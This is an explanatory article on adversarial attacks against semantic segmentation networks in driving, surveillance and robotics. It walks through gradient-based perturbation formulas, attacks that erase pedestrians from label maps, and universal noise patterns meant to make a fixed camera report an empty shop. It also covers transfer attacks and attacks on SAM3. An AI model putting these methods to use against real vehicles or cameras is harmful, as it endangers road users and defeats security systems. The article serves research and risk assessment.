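# Security risks of semantic segmentation in automated driving, video surveillance and robotics

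## What semantic segmentation does in cars, cameras and robots

Semantic segmentation is a computer vision task in which a program gives every pixel of an image one class from a fixed list, such as road, building, person or sky. The output is a label map, a grid the same size as the image with a class for each pixel. Machines can act on this map. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Metzen, Kumar and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Freiburg gave automated driving, video surveillance and robotics as examples of its use. They also showed that noise a person would barely notice can corrupt the map, which makes its use in machines a security matter.

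A label map does not separate individual objects of the same class. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder become one region of person pixels, and the map does not show how many people are in it. Object detection produces a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence score, but no outlines. Instance segmentation draws a separate pixel outline for each person or car. Semantic segmentation is well suited to things that can't be counted, such as road surface. A rectangle around the road is useless because the road in a street photograph runs under and around nearly everything else, but a region of road pixels is close to what a steering program needs.

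### How a network produces the map

The standard design has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. At several points it drops most of the positions, so the grid shrinks and each remaining cell summarises a larger part of the image. Cells deep in the encoder hold good evidence about what is in the image but poor evidence about where it is. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, described this as a tension between semantics and location, and many later designs build on their way of handling it. They started with networks that name the subject of a whole image. The last layers of these networks discard position, so Shelhamer and colleagues rewrote those layers as convolutions, which made the networks return a grid of answers instead of one. With AlexNet,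 an early image classifier, a 500 by 500 pixel image produced a 10 by 10 grid.

The decoder enlarges that coarse grid to the size of the image. Enlargement alone blurs outlines, so skip connections bring in finer detail from earlier encoder layers. The network then outputs a probability for each class at each pixel, and the label map records the most probable class. FCN-8s, the network that Metzen and colleagues attacked, has this design with two skip connections.

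Such networks can run at close to video speed. In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) tested ICNet, which processes each image at three scales. On images of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, it produced 19 maps a second on one Nvidia graphics card and 26 on another, with about two million labels in each map. Newer models such as SegFormer use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another directly. In both designs, a pixel's label depends on a wide area around it, so a change in one place can alter labels some distance away.

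### Cityscapes and the mIoU score

Much of the research on attacks uses Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs described in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016). The team drove a car with a stereo camera through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, from spring to autumn. Annotators outlined everything in 5,000 images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image, and labelled another 20,000 roughly. When different annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, so even the human labels are not fully consistent. The team published the labels of 2,975 training images and 500 validation images and withheld those of 1,525 test images. It chose not to record in heavy rain or snow, so attack results on Cityscapes describe streets in daylight and decent weather.

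The annotators used 30 classes, 19 of which are used in the benchmark. According to the Cityscapes website, the 19 are road and sidewalk; person and rider; car, truck, bus, motorcycle, bicycle and vehicles on rails; building, wall and fence; pole, traffic sign and traffic light; vegetation and terrain; and sky. A network trained on these classes has no label for a deer or a fallen crate, so it gives each of their pixels the most probable of the 19 labels.

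Plain accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label, would flatter a model that handles roads and buildings well and misses every pedestrian, because people fill so little of the picture. Researchers therefore report mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For a single class the formula is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the pixels that the model correctly gave the class, FP the pixels that it wrongly gave the class, and FN the pixels of the class that it missed. Suppose the images contain 1,000 person pixels. The model labels 900 of them correctly, misses 100, and puts the person label on 100 pixels of pavement. The IoU for persons is 900 / (900 + 100 + 100), or 900/1,100, about 0.82. The average of this figure over all classes is the mIoU.

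That average can hide the errors that matter most for safety. If an attacker erased every person in the example and left the other classes' scores alone, the person IoU would fall from 0.82 to zero, but the mean over 19 classes would drop by only about four percentage points. Large objects also dominate the count, so Cordts and colleagues added a second score, for people and vehicles only, that corrects for the size of each object. Their best FCN-8s model scored 65.3% on mIoU and 41.7% on the corrected score.

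Cordts and colleagues built a "prediction" that ignored the image and gave each position its most common label, and it scored about 10% mIoU. An attack that pushes a model down to 10% mIoU has therefore left almost nothing useful in its output.

### What each machine takes from the map

A car's software needs to find the free road ahead and any people or vehicles on it. The segmentation map is flat, so the software also needs distances, which it can get from a second camera, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). If the network labels a person's pixels as road, the car may fail to brake. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues produced the opposite error by pasting a computed pattern into street photographs, which made a network report fence or sidewalk in the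 middle of the road. They warned that this could cause sudden braking and swerving, though they tested only photographs and no vehicle.

Segmentation is easier for a fixed surveillance camera because the background hardly changes. Software can store the label map of an empty shop and compare each new map with it. If pixels change from "floor" to "person", somebody has come in. Metzen and colleagues imagined an attacker hiding burglars in a jewellery shop by making the network return the map of the empty room.

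Robots need other classes. A tractor has to distinguish passable ground from impassable ground. A drone has to find a flat patch without people, water or wires before it lands, and a robot arm has to separate the pixels of a cup from those of the table. The Cityscapes list has no classes useful to the arm and few useful to the drone, so an attack that works on street photographs has to be tested again on each of these machines.

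### What manufacturers have disclosed

Bosch sells cameras that use segmentation, but it describes a narrower role for the method than the 2017 scenario of vanished pedestrians assumes. In its MPC4-T truck camera, segmentation distinguishes the roadway from the shoulder when lane markings have faded or the weather is bad, according to Bosch's web page *Functionality and features of the multi purpose camera* (as of August 2026). Bosch links emergency braking to object detection, and it combines the camera images with data from up to five radar sensors. In Bosch's camera for cars, according to its *Operation principle of the multi purpose camera*, preprogrammed algorithms recognise vehicles and cyclists, a second method tracks the motion of pixels to find kerbs and barriers, and neural networks learn to classify objects such as parked cars and use segmentation to separate the road from the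 surfaces beside it. An attacker who erased the person class from the segmentation's label map might not affect braking, but Bosch does not explain whether the map also feeds the braking decision.

Carmakers confirm that they use segmentation but give little detail. The Next Platform's *Subaru Drives Its EyeSight System Forward With AI Augmentation* (2024) reported that Subaru uses its own network to identify objects and segment images from EyeSight, its driver-assistance system. In July 2026, Tesla's recruiting page, *AI & Robotics*, described per-camera networks that perform semantic segmentation, object detection and depth estimation. That text may be old. A March 2025 version on Tesla's Chinese site had the same paragraph, including the count of 48 networks, but with "Autopilot" where the later version has "Self-Driving". The page is good evidence that Tesla has used segmentation, but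 weaker evidence about the software in its cars today.

Farming offers the clearest example of pixel labels controlling a machine's movement. John Deere (2022) announced an autonomous tractor whose network classifies each pixel in about 100 milliseconds and determines whether the machine drives on or stops. Joe Liefer, a project manager at the company, explained in DTN's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) that staff label pixels as ground, dirt, sky or tree, and that the video processor sends the tractor a request to stop when something is in front of it. Deere does not use the term "semantic segmentation" in these accounts, but the term means assigning a class to every pixel. The newer version has sixteen cameras, and on its product page in December 2025, John Deere described software that evaluates every pixel and determines whether an area is safe to drive over, again in about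 100 milliseconds. John Deere (2025) had referred farmers to its dealers for availability that autumn, so the system had moved from demonstration to commercial product.

For surveillance, by contrast, the evidence suggests object detection rather than semantic segmentation. Axis Communications, a Swedish camera maker, preinstalls software that detects, classifies, tracks and counts people and vehicles. Its datasheets (Axis Communications, 2023, 2025) describe an overlay of coloured boxes around objects, which is the output of object detection. One company's product does not show what the rest of the industry does, but it does not support the jewellery-shop scenario.

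In these accounts, neither Bosch nor Tesla explains how its software weighs a label map against radar, detected objects or the previous second of video. An outsider may therefore be able to confirm that a product segments images but not predict what it would do if only the label map were wrong.

The designs are also changing. Some developers now use occupancy grids, which divide the space around the vehicle into cells and estimate whether something fills each one. Bosch (2025) listed video-only occupancy grids for parking among the exhibits at its Experience Days. Tesla's recruiting page describes networks that combine the images from all cameras into a view from above, including the road layout and three-dimensional objects. Developers of end-to-end driving models go further and train a network to turn camera images into a driving plan or steering commands without a hand-designed label map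 in between. According to the unofficial compilation *Tesla FSD Perception Stack* (kvynlim, 2026), Tesla has used such an architecture since version 12 of its driving software, though the compilation also has a chapter on segmentation. Without confirmation from Tesla, this claim remains tentative. If a planner never uses a label map, an attack on the map cannot affect its plan. However, the newer networks still take camera pixels as input, and researchers have attacked end-to-end models too.

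### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, computed to make a model err. Random noise is less effective because neural networks cope with it fairly well. A targeted attack forces a chosen output, such as a street without pedestrians, while an untargeted attack tries to cause as much error as possible, of any kind. The attacker can compute an image-specific perturbation for a single photograph, or a universal one meant to work also on photographs not used in the computation.

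The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. Image files usually store colour values from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the scale. Bär and colleagues used this budget on a Cityscapes photograph and got a drastically different label map from an image that looked almost unchanged. This kind of limit applies to an attacker who can edit the image data. An attacker who works with printed patterns instead makes an adversarial patch, a visible pattern of limited size that can use any colours and is placed somewhere in the scene.

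A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, the millions of numbers set during training, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Metzen and colleagues assumed an attacker of this kind. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and often builds the attack on a substitute model, hoping that it will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the real one. Transfer can fail badly. Shekhar and colleagues computed a patch for each of seven segmentation networks and tried every patch on every network. The patch for BiSeNetV2 cut that network's mIoU to 0.30, compared with 0.68 for a patch of random noise, but the other six networks scored almost exactly the same with it as with random noise. This is encouraging for makers who keep their weights secret. However, the experiment covered only one type of patch, always in the centre of the image, and the result has little bearing on an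 attacker who extracts the weights from a product he has bought.

### From a fooled model to harm

A wrong label map does not injure anyone by itself. The argument that fooling a model leads to real harm requires five premises to be true. For illustration only, if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

1. An attacker can rewrite the label map, with a change that people overlook or take for something harmless.
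2. One pattern works on many images. The camera of a moving car delivers a new image many times a second, and whoever places a pattern in the street cannot know those images in advance.
3. The attacker can deliver the pattern physically, through changes of distance, angle and light. Metzen and colleagues left most of this problem to later work. Bär and colleagues pointed to a possible way around it: cars that exchange sensor data by radio might also receive a manipulated image that way.
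4. The error survives the rest of the machine. A mistake in the model's output is a component-level effect; harm needs a system-level effect, an unsafe action by the whole vehicle or robot after radar, tracking over time and any human supervisor have had their chance to correct it.
5. Defences do not stop the attack, even though the manufacturer can train the model against known attacks or monitor it for signs of one. The hard test for any defence is an adaptive attack, which the attacker computes with knowledge of that defence.

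## How a small change to an image rewrites the label map

The first premise is easiest to test on a single photograph that the attacker already has. If the attacker also has the weights of an undefended network and plenty of computing time, changing each colour value by a few levels out of 255 is enough to remove the people from the label map or make almost all of it wrong. The basic method comes from attacks on image classifiers, which have one output to change. A label map for a photograph of 1,024 by 512 pixels has about half a million outputs, and altering the image to change one of them can make others harder to change.

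### The attack step by step

Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the one they want. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. At a single pixel the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the wanted label. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a whole label map, Metzen and colleagues took the average over all pixels:

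J(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ (−log pᵢ)

Here x is the image, y is a complete label map, N is the number of pixels, and pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to y's label at pixel i. In a targeted attack, y is the map the attacker wants and the attacker lowers J, while in an untargeted attack, y is the correct map and the attacker raises J.

To find out which way to change the image, he computes the gradient of J. For every colour value of every pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. He then takes a small step, computes the gradient again on the altered image, and repeats. With ξ for the noise, the targeted version is

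ξ₀ = 0

ξₙ₊₁ = Clip_ε { ξₙ − α × sign(∇ₓ J(x + ξₙ, y)) }

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size, so every value moves by the step size α. The clipping function cuts back any change larger than ε. For an untargeted attack, the minus sign before α becomes a plus. Researchers call this family of attacks projected gradient descent, or PGD.

If α = 1 and ε = 10, a colour value that starts at 120 can fall to 119, then to 118, but it stops at 110 even if a lower value would reduce the loss further. Each change has little effect on its own, but the attacker moves all of the photograph's colour values, about 1.6 million, in the direction that helps him. Their effects add up, whereas those of random noise largely cancel out.

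### Removing people from one photograph

Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, used this method to remove people from the label maps of Cityscapes photographs. They ran an FCN-8s on each photograph and gave every person pixel in its label map the label of the nearest pixel that was not a person. The target was the resulting map, which showed a plausible street without people. At ε = 10, their rule for the number of steps allows about a dozen.

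With ε at about 10, an average of over 85% of the person pixels in the validation photographs lost their label, while over 97% of the other pixels kept theirs. Both figures compare the network's output with its earlier output, so they exclude people it had missed from the start. The average also doesn't show whether the remaining person pixels, under 15%, were scattered specks, which might not make a car react, or a whole pedestrian, which would.

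Fischer and colleagues then kept only the noise that lay on the people. In their example, most of the person pixels still lost their label. At small ε, the background kept its labels even better than with the full noise, but fewer people disappeared. That number recovered as ε grew. The team concluded that the noise on the people causes most of the effect. They had computed the noise for the whole image and cut it down afterwards, so an attacker who optimised it for those areas from the start could probably do better.

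Their FCN-8s was a mediocre network, with an IoU of 55.5%, and they left stronger networks to later work. Bär and colleagues repeated the attack on ICNet, which scored 67% mIoU in their tests. At ε = 10, they removed the pedestrians from the label map of one photograph and the cars from that of another, while the other classes stayed in place. Two hand-picked photographs are too few to tell how often the attack works, but they show that it does not require a weak network.

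### Pixels that pull in opposite directions

Neighbouring pixels of the label map depend on overlapping areas of the photograph, so the attacker can't choose the noise for one output without affecting others. Metzen and colleagues pointed out that the gradients for two outputs may even have opposite signs. Suppose that raising one colour value by one level lowers the loss at pixel A by 0.3 and raises it at pixel B by 0.2. The average loss falls, so the attacker raises the value, which moves B away from its target.

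Sacrificing progress on pixel B to improve pixel A makes sense only while A does not yet have its target label. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so raising A's target-label probability from 0.8 to 0.9 still lowers the loss, even though it sets B back and changes nothing in the label map.

Metzen and colleagues therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once the network predicted the target label there with a confidence above 0.75. In the example, A drops out of the sum and B alone determines the direction of the step. If the confidence at A later falls below 0.75, A counts again. With this change and ε = 10, noise computed for each image separately hid nearly all pedestrian pixels in the Cityscapes validation photographs and left the labels of nearly all other pixels unchanged. The team included this test mainly as a baseline for universal noise.

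### Effort spent on pixels that are already wrong

Untargeted attacks have a related problem, because pixels that are already misclassified can influence the attack more than pixels the attacker still needs to change. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the true class, the cross-entropy changes with that class's score at a rate of magnitude 1 − p. A misclassified pixel with p = 0.05 therefore has a weight of 0.95, while a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 has a weight of only 0.1. The misclassified pixel has more than nine times the influence of the other, although the attacker gains nothing by making it more wrong.

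*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) separates the pixels at every step of the attack into those the model labels correctly and those it labels wrongly. It multiplies the loss of the correct pixels by 1 − λ and that of the wrong ones by λ. In an attack of T steps, λ at step t is (t − 1)/(2T). It starts at zero, when only the correct pixels count, and rises to almost one half, when both groups count almost equally. Keeping λ at zero throughout works less well, because a pixel that the attacker ignores can return to its correct label as the noise changes.

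*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the two groups with a continuous weight for each pixel. The weight is the cosine similarity between the network's probabilities at that pixel and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. It is close to 1 where the network is confidently right and close to 0 where it is confidently wrong. Because the weight changes smoothly, a pixel near the boundary between right and wrong can't abruptly change the attack's direction. In the paper's measurements, the gradient changed direction less often than under plain PGD or SegPGD.

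The newest of these methods, from May 2026, makes the scale adjustable. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replaced −log p with the Tsallis cross-entropy,

(1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^(1−q), so pixels with p = (1 − q)/(2 − q) contribute most to it. This probability is 0.75 at q = −2 and 0.5 at q = 0. As q approaches 1, it falls to zero and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. No fixed q gave the strongest attack on every model and budget, so Matyasko and colleagues raised q from −2 to 1 during a run. The attack therefore focuses first on pixels the network is fairly sure about, then on less certain ones.

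The table below shows each rule's pull on the two example pixels. The CosPGD values hold if one other class has all the remaining probability and the weight is treated as fixed within a step.

| Method | Pull of the wrong pixel (p = 0.05) | Pull of the right pixel (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.24 | 0.075 |
| CosPGD | 0.05 | 0.10 |
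| TsallisPGD, start (q = −2) | 0.0001 | 0.073 |
| TsallisPGD, two thirds through (q = 0) | 0.048 | 0.090 |

Only the ratio within a row matters, because the sign function discards the overall scale. Halfway through a SegPGD run, the misclassified pixel still contributes about three times as much to the gradient as the correctly classified one. In CosPGD and the early part of TsallisPGD, the correctly classified pixel contributes more.

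### How much the better attacks add

Plain PGD is already very effective against an undefended network. Gu and colleagues used it at ε = 8 to attack PSPNet, a network that combines local detail with information from large parts of the image. Its mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 73.98% to 0.96% after ten steps and to 0.27% after a hundred. Both scores are far below the 10% that a map drawn without looking at the photograph would get. These tests use the human labels as the correct map. An attacker in the street doesn't have those labels but can use the network's own output instead.

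On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class, Agnihotri and colleagues found a larger gap. Plain PGD reduced a DeepLabV3 network to 6.79% mIoU, SegPGD to 2.69%, and CosPGD to almost zero after 100 steps. In one example, PGD and SegPGD spread a single class over most of the picture, so the one region where that class belonged was still correct. CosPGD changed that region too. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Gu and colleagues reduced a DeepLabV3 network to 2.85% on the same dataset with 100 steps of plain PGD and the same ε. Differences between trained copies of an architecture, or between test set-ups, can evidently affect the result as much as the choice of attack.

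Matyasko and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing six attacks on seven models at three budgets each, with 300 steps per attack. TsallisPGD had the best average rank, 1.38 by pixel accuracy and 1.57 by mIoU. The runners-up averaged 2.43 and 2.57, and plain PGD came last almost everywhere, averaging 5.95 and 5.86. Counting ties, TsallisPGD won 16 of the 21 settings on accuracy and 13 on mIoU. On one hardened model at ε = 12, TsallisPGD cut mIoU to 9.7%, compared with 10.1% for the best older method and 23.2% for plain PGD. Its lead over the best older method is often less than a point, and on some models it lost.

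The same comparison includes very small perturbations. At ε = 0.25, plain PGD cut the mIoU of an undefended PSPNet on Cityscapes from 68.6% to 12.9%, and TsallisPGD cut it to 5.6%. An ordinary image file can't store a quarter of an intensity level, so saving the image would round this noise away. But at ε = 1, the smallest change such a file can store, plain PGD cut mIoU to 1.0% and TsallisPGD cut it to 0.0%.

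The reweighting therefore adds little support to the first premise for ordinary networks, because a much simpler attack already defeats them. It matters more when testing a hardened network, because a weak attack can make a fragile model look safe. Gu and colleagues tested a hardened network whose mIoU was 28.8% after ten steps of PGD and 4% after a hundred.

### Early evidence of robustness

For a few years researchers had some reason to think segmentation networks were more robust than classifiers. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to attack both tasks. At each step, its method, Dense Adversary Generation, counts only the pixels that the network still labels correctly. Gu and colleagues describe it as roughly SegPGD with λ fixed at zero, and say such early attacks needed more than 100 steps.

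In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2018) compared many architectures. Bär and colleagues report that networks that process the image at several scales were often the most robust, and that light networks were almost as robust as heavy ones. Arnab and colleagues also found that attacks using one large step did more damage on Cityscapes than attacks using many small steps, the opposite of what had been seen with classifiers. They suspected that this was peculiar to Cityscapes, because it did not happen on Pascal VOC.

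Bär and colleagues saw the same odd result on ICNet but did not investigate the cause. Gu and colleagues, working with other networks, reported that single-step attacks are too weak for segmentation, so the finding is not general. Matyasko and colleagues regard the early belief in robustness as a mistake and trace it to attacks that simply averaged the loss over all pixels. The later scores support their view. Processing at several scales did not protect ICNet either. Bär and colleagues had chosen the network partly because of Arnab's result, but they still removed pedestrians from its output.

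### Noise in one place, errors in another

Fischer and colleagues found that the noise on the people mattered most, but they tested only an FCN, whose label for each pixel depends mainly on nearby pixels. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) put faint noise only in regions outside the objects they wanted to relabel, such as road users. The noise barely affected the FCN but did affect other networks, and the more accurate ones were more sensitive.

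The likely reason is that those networks became accurate by using context from distant parts of the image. PSPNet, for instance, averages features over large areas and gives the result to every pixel. This helps it tell a bus from a building when both are grey and flat, but it also lets a disturbance in one corner change labels far away. That is useful to an attacker, who can hardly put a pattern on every pedestrian but may control a stretch of wall.

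Context can also work against the attacker. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *SegTrans* that a network uses related objects to help it label disturbed ones. For example, a motorcycle is good evidence that the blurred shape above it is a rider. When they removed the background from their test images, attacks succeeded markedly more often. The two findings are compatible, because noise on an object alone has to overcome the evidence around it, while noise that also corrupts the surroundings turns that evidence to the attacker's advantage.

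### Attackers who lack the model

The attacks described so far assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights. An attacker without them must make the noise on a substitute model and rely on it also fooling the target. Xie and colleagues found that their noise transferred poorly between architectures, and Arnab and colleagues found that noise often failed after the image was rescaled, so for a time keeping the weights secret seemed to offer decent protection.

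Song and colleagues designed SegTrans to get around this. They divide the photograph into 16 cells, keep a random rectangle in each and black out the rest. Each step of the attack uses five such masked copies. The noise has to work on fragments of the scene, so it depends less on how the substitute processes the whole image. They tested it at ε = 8 on four convolutional networks with three different encoders, and their "attack success rate" is the drop in mIoU, in points.

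On Cityscapes, SegTrans noise computed on an FCN lowered a DeepLabV3+'s score from 64.1% to 3.5%, while plain PGD noise lowered it to 19.8%. A PSPNet's score fell from 60.6% to 11.1% with SegTrans noise from an FCN, and to 41.9% with plain PGD noise. Averaged over twelve such pairings on two datasets, SegTrans lowered scores by 8.55 points more than EBAD, the strongest earlier method, which needs several substitute models and takes about twice as long.

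Part of the gain over plain PGD comes from stronger noise. Both attacks had the same limit of 8 levels, but Song and colleagues' signal-to-noise figures imply a typical change of about 7.5 levels for SegTrans and 3.2 for PGD. MI-FGSM, an older attack that carries part of each step's direction into the next, is a fairer comparison because it reached about 6.4 levels. It left 13.6% on the DeepLabV3+ and 26.9% on the PSPNet, so SegTrans keeps most of its advantage on the PSPNet when the noise is of similar strength.

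The encoder makes a large difference. The PSPNet lost 58.7 of its 60.6 mIoU points when the FCN substitute had the same ResNet-50 encoder, and 49.5 when the substitute had a small MobileNet encoder. The hardest case on Cityscapes was a PSPNet with a MobileNet encoder, which kept 23.7% mIoU under noise from an FCN with the larger ResNet-101. Song and colleagues report a success rate above 50% across 288 settings, but many of their individual results are lower. A manufacturer that uses a popular public encoder makes it easier for an attacker to guess the encoder, while training an unusual design probably gives some protection.

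These results apply more narrowly than the scores suggest. Each substitute had the same list of classes as its target, all the networks were convolutional, and none came from a commercial product. The attacks were also untargeted, and ruining a label map through a substitute is much easier than dictating its content. When Metzen and colleagues applied a universal pattern made for FCN-8s to PSPNet, it wrecked the output but did not produce the scene they had chosen. A ruined map may still endanger a car, but it is easier to notice than an otherwise normal map with the pedestrians missing.

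Speed is a further obstacle, even for an attacker who has the weights. On a machine with two Nvidia A100 graphics cards, Song and colleagues processed about 2.2 Cityscapes images a second with SegTrans and 2.9 with plain PGD. Bär and colleagues consider 20 images a second a realistic rate for a car's camera. An attacker who computes new noise for every image would need far more hardware or a much faster method, and would have to alter each image before the network received it.

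## How one noise pattern can make a fixed camera report an empty scene

Computing new noise for every frame is too slow for live video, but an attacker can prepare a universal perturbation in advance. This is a single grid of colour changes, each no larger than ε. The attacker computes it on one set of images and then adds it unchanged to others, without running the network again.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations for image classifiers, where one noise pattern changed the network's answer for most photographs. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) give the usual explanation in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. The noise changes an answer only if it pushes an image across a boundary between two classes. The shortest way across differs from image to image, but the boundaries near different images are correlated, so a push in one of a few shared directions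 takes many images across.

That explains why one pattern can cause errors on many images, but Metzen and colleagues wanted to choose the errors. They needed a pattern that would make the model output the same prescribed label map for any photograph. They were surprised that such patterns exist, because an attacker can't choose the noise for each label separately.

### Computing the pattern

The prescribed map is the static target. With a fixed camera, the attacker can take the label map that the network produces at a time t₀, before the burglars arrive, and require it at every later time:

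yₜ = ŷ(t₀) for all t > t₀

Here ŷ(t₀) is the network's label map at t₀, and yₜ is the map the attacker wants at time t. He then gathers m training images. Nobody has to label them by hand, because the target is the same for all of them. The pattern Ξ starts at zero and changes step by step:

Ξ₀ = 0

Ξₙ₊₁ = Clip_ε { Ξₙ − α × sign( (1/m) × Σₖ ∇ₓ J(xₖ + Ξₙ, y) ) }

where xₖ is the k-th training image and y is the static target. The only difference from the attack on a single photograph is that the attacker averages the gradient over all the training images before each step. Suppose there are three images, and the gradients for one colour value are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. The average is about 0.07, so the attacker lowers that value by one step in all three. This helps with the first two images and does harm with the third. Over many steps, the pattern keeps what works on most images and loses what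 suits only a few.

Metzen and colleagues took 60 steps with α = 1. With 2,975 training images, that means 178,500 gradient computations, but the attacker can do them days before the attack.

### The test on street photographs

The team used the whole Cityscapes training set to compute its patterns for an FCN-8s network, then tested them on the 500 validation photographs. The success rate is the share of pixels where the network's label matched the target.

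| ε | Training images | Unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 96.3% |

The pattern works almost as well on new photographs as on those used to compute it. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the large training set and the unchanging target. At ε = 10, a person still sees the original street and has to look closely to notice the noise.

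The pattern resembles a faint sketch of the target scene. For example, the noise consists mostly of horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When the team gave the network the noise alone, it returned a map very similar to the target. Metzen and colleagues suspect that the attack exploits neural networks' ability to cope with changes in contrast. A network that recognises a building in poor contrast may also respond to a very faint drawing of one.

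These results come from a different situation than the burglary, because Cityscapes has no footage from fixed cameras. The target was the human-drawn label map of an arbitrary street scene in Mönchengladbach, unrelated to the photographs under attack. Metzen and colleagues considered this harder than the surveillance case, and they are probably right, because in a shop the background already has the labels the attacker wants, and he can compute the noise from footage of that one room.

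However, this success rate would be almost useless for judging whether the attack hides a person in a shop. A person 80 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall covers about 3% of a map of 1,024 by 512 pixels. If the network labels everything else as usual, its map matches that of the empty shop on about 97% of the pixels even without an attack, which is higher than the 96.3% in the table. A better test would measure how many of the person's pixels change label, which this experiment did not do.

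The street test has a milder version of the same problem. Photographs taken from a car tend to have road at the bottom, buildings at the sides and sky at the top, so any two label maps agree to some extent. Metzen and colleagues don't report how well the maps matched the target without noise, so the 60.9% match at ε = 2 could reflect a large effect or a small one. The missing baseline matters less at ε = 10, because two unrelated streets are unlikely to agree on close to 91% of their pixels.

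### Other cameras and other networks

The pattern also worked fairly well on images from another camera. Metzen and colleagues added it to images from CamVid, a separate collection of street scenes, without adapting the network or the noise. On average, the network gave 78% of the pixels the target label. An attacker who knows the network may therefore not need footage from the exact camera he wants to fool, provided that he has footage of similar scenes.

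The noise made for the FCN almost completely destroyed the output of another network, PSPNet, but did not make it match the attacker's target. PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, and the IoU between its output and the target was very low, at 9.5%. That last figure isn't comparable with the 91% and 78% above, which count matching pixels.

A noise pattern that only corrupts the label map can be worse for a burglar than no attack, because software that compares each label map with that of the empty shop would find differences all over the picture and could raise an alarm. To avoid this, the burglar needs to compute the pattern on the network the camera uses, or at least on one much more similar to it than an FCN is to a PSPNet.

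### Universal attacks since 2024

Later attacks do more damage. In *PB-UAP*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attacked PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab with universal noise at ε = 10. They reasoned that fine noise loses much of its effect inside a large, even surface because the network uses neighbouring pixels to smooth it out. PB-UAP therefore also changes the image's low frequencies, which are the gradual shifts in brightness and colour across an object, and pushes the network's last-layer features away from their normal values.

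On Cityscapes, PB-UAP reduced the mIoU of six networks from between 56% and 65% on clean images to between 3% and 9%. On Pascal VOC, a PSPNet with a MobileNet encoder scored 66.7% on clean images, 34.8% under a universal version of SegPGD, an older method, and 10.5% under PB-UAP. All of these networks are older convolutional designs. The attack is also untargeted, so it has the same drawback for a burglar as the PSPNet noise described above.

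The newest universal attacks target SAM3, a 2025 model from Meta that outlines whatever the user names in words or marks with a point or a box. SAM3 has no fixed list of classes, so it does not perform semantic segmentation in the strict sense. But surveillance software could prompt it with "person" on every frame, and then even a crude attack might let the burglar go undetected. A ruined FCN map is visibly wrong, but if SAM3 misses the only person in a room, it returns the same result as for an empty room.

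In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) computed one noise pattern from only 100 images. They measured its effect by mask AP, a score out of 100 for finding the right objects and outlining them accurately. With a noise budget of ε = 8, the model's average score over five datasets fell from 59.4 to 18.7. The model still scored 56.7 at ε = 4, but only 5.8 at ε = 16.

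For each candidate object, SAM3 multiplies the probability that the candidate fits the phrase by the probability that the named thing is in the image at all. Wang and colleagues' attack worked best when its score part targeted both probabilities, which reduced SAM3's score to 18.7. Targeting only the individual candidates left the score at 37.5. Targeting only the second probability left it at 57.3, even though all candidates share that probability and lowering it should make every person disappear together.

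Video models also store information from earlier frames, which could help them keep track of a burglar who appeared before the noise began. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) tested this in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, using models that follow an object after a user marks it in the first frame. The attack corrupts what the model stores about the object at the start, and in later frames it evens out the internal signal that shows where the object is.

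On a standard set of clips, SAM3 scored 92.2 out of 100 at following the object when there was no noise, and 8.4 when the pattern was on every frame. It scored 9.6 when the noise began on the second frame, so a clean first frame hardly helped. On a harder set of clips, the attack lowered the score less, from 60.3 to 24.6. The attack still had an effect when Shen and colleagues gave the model the correct outline again every other frame.

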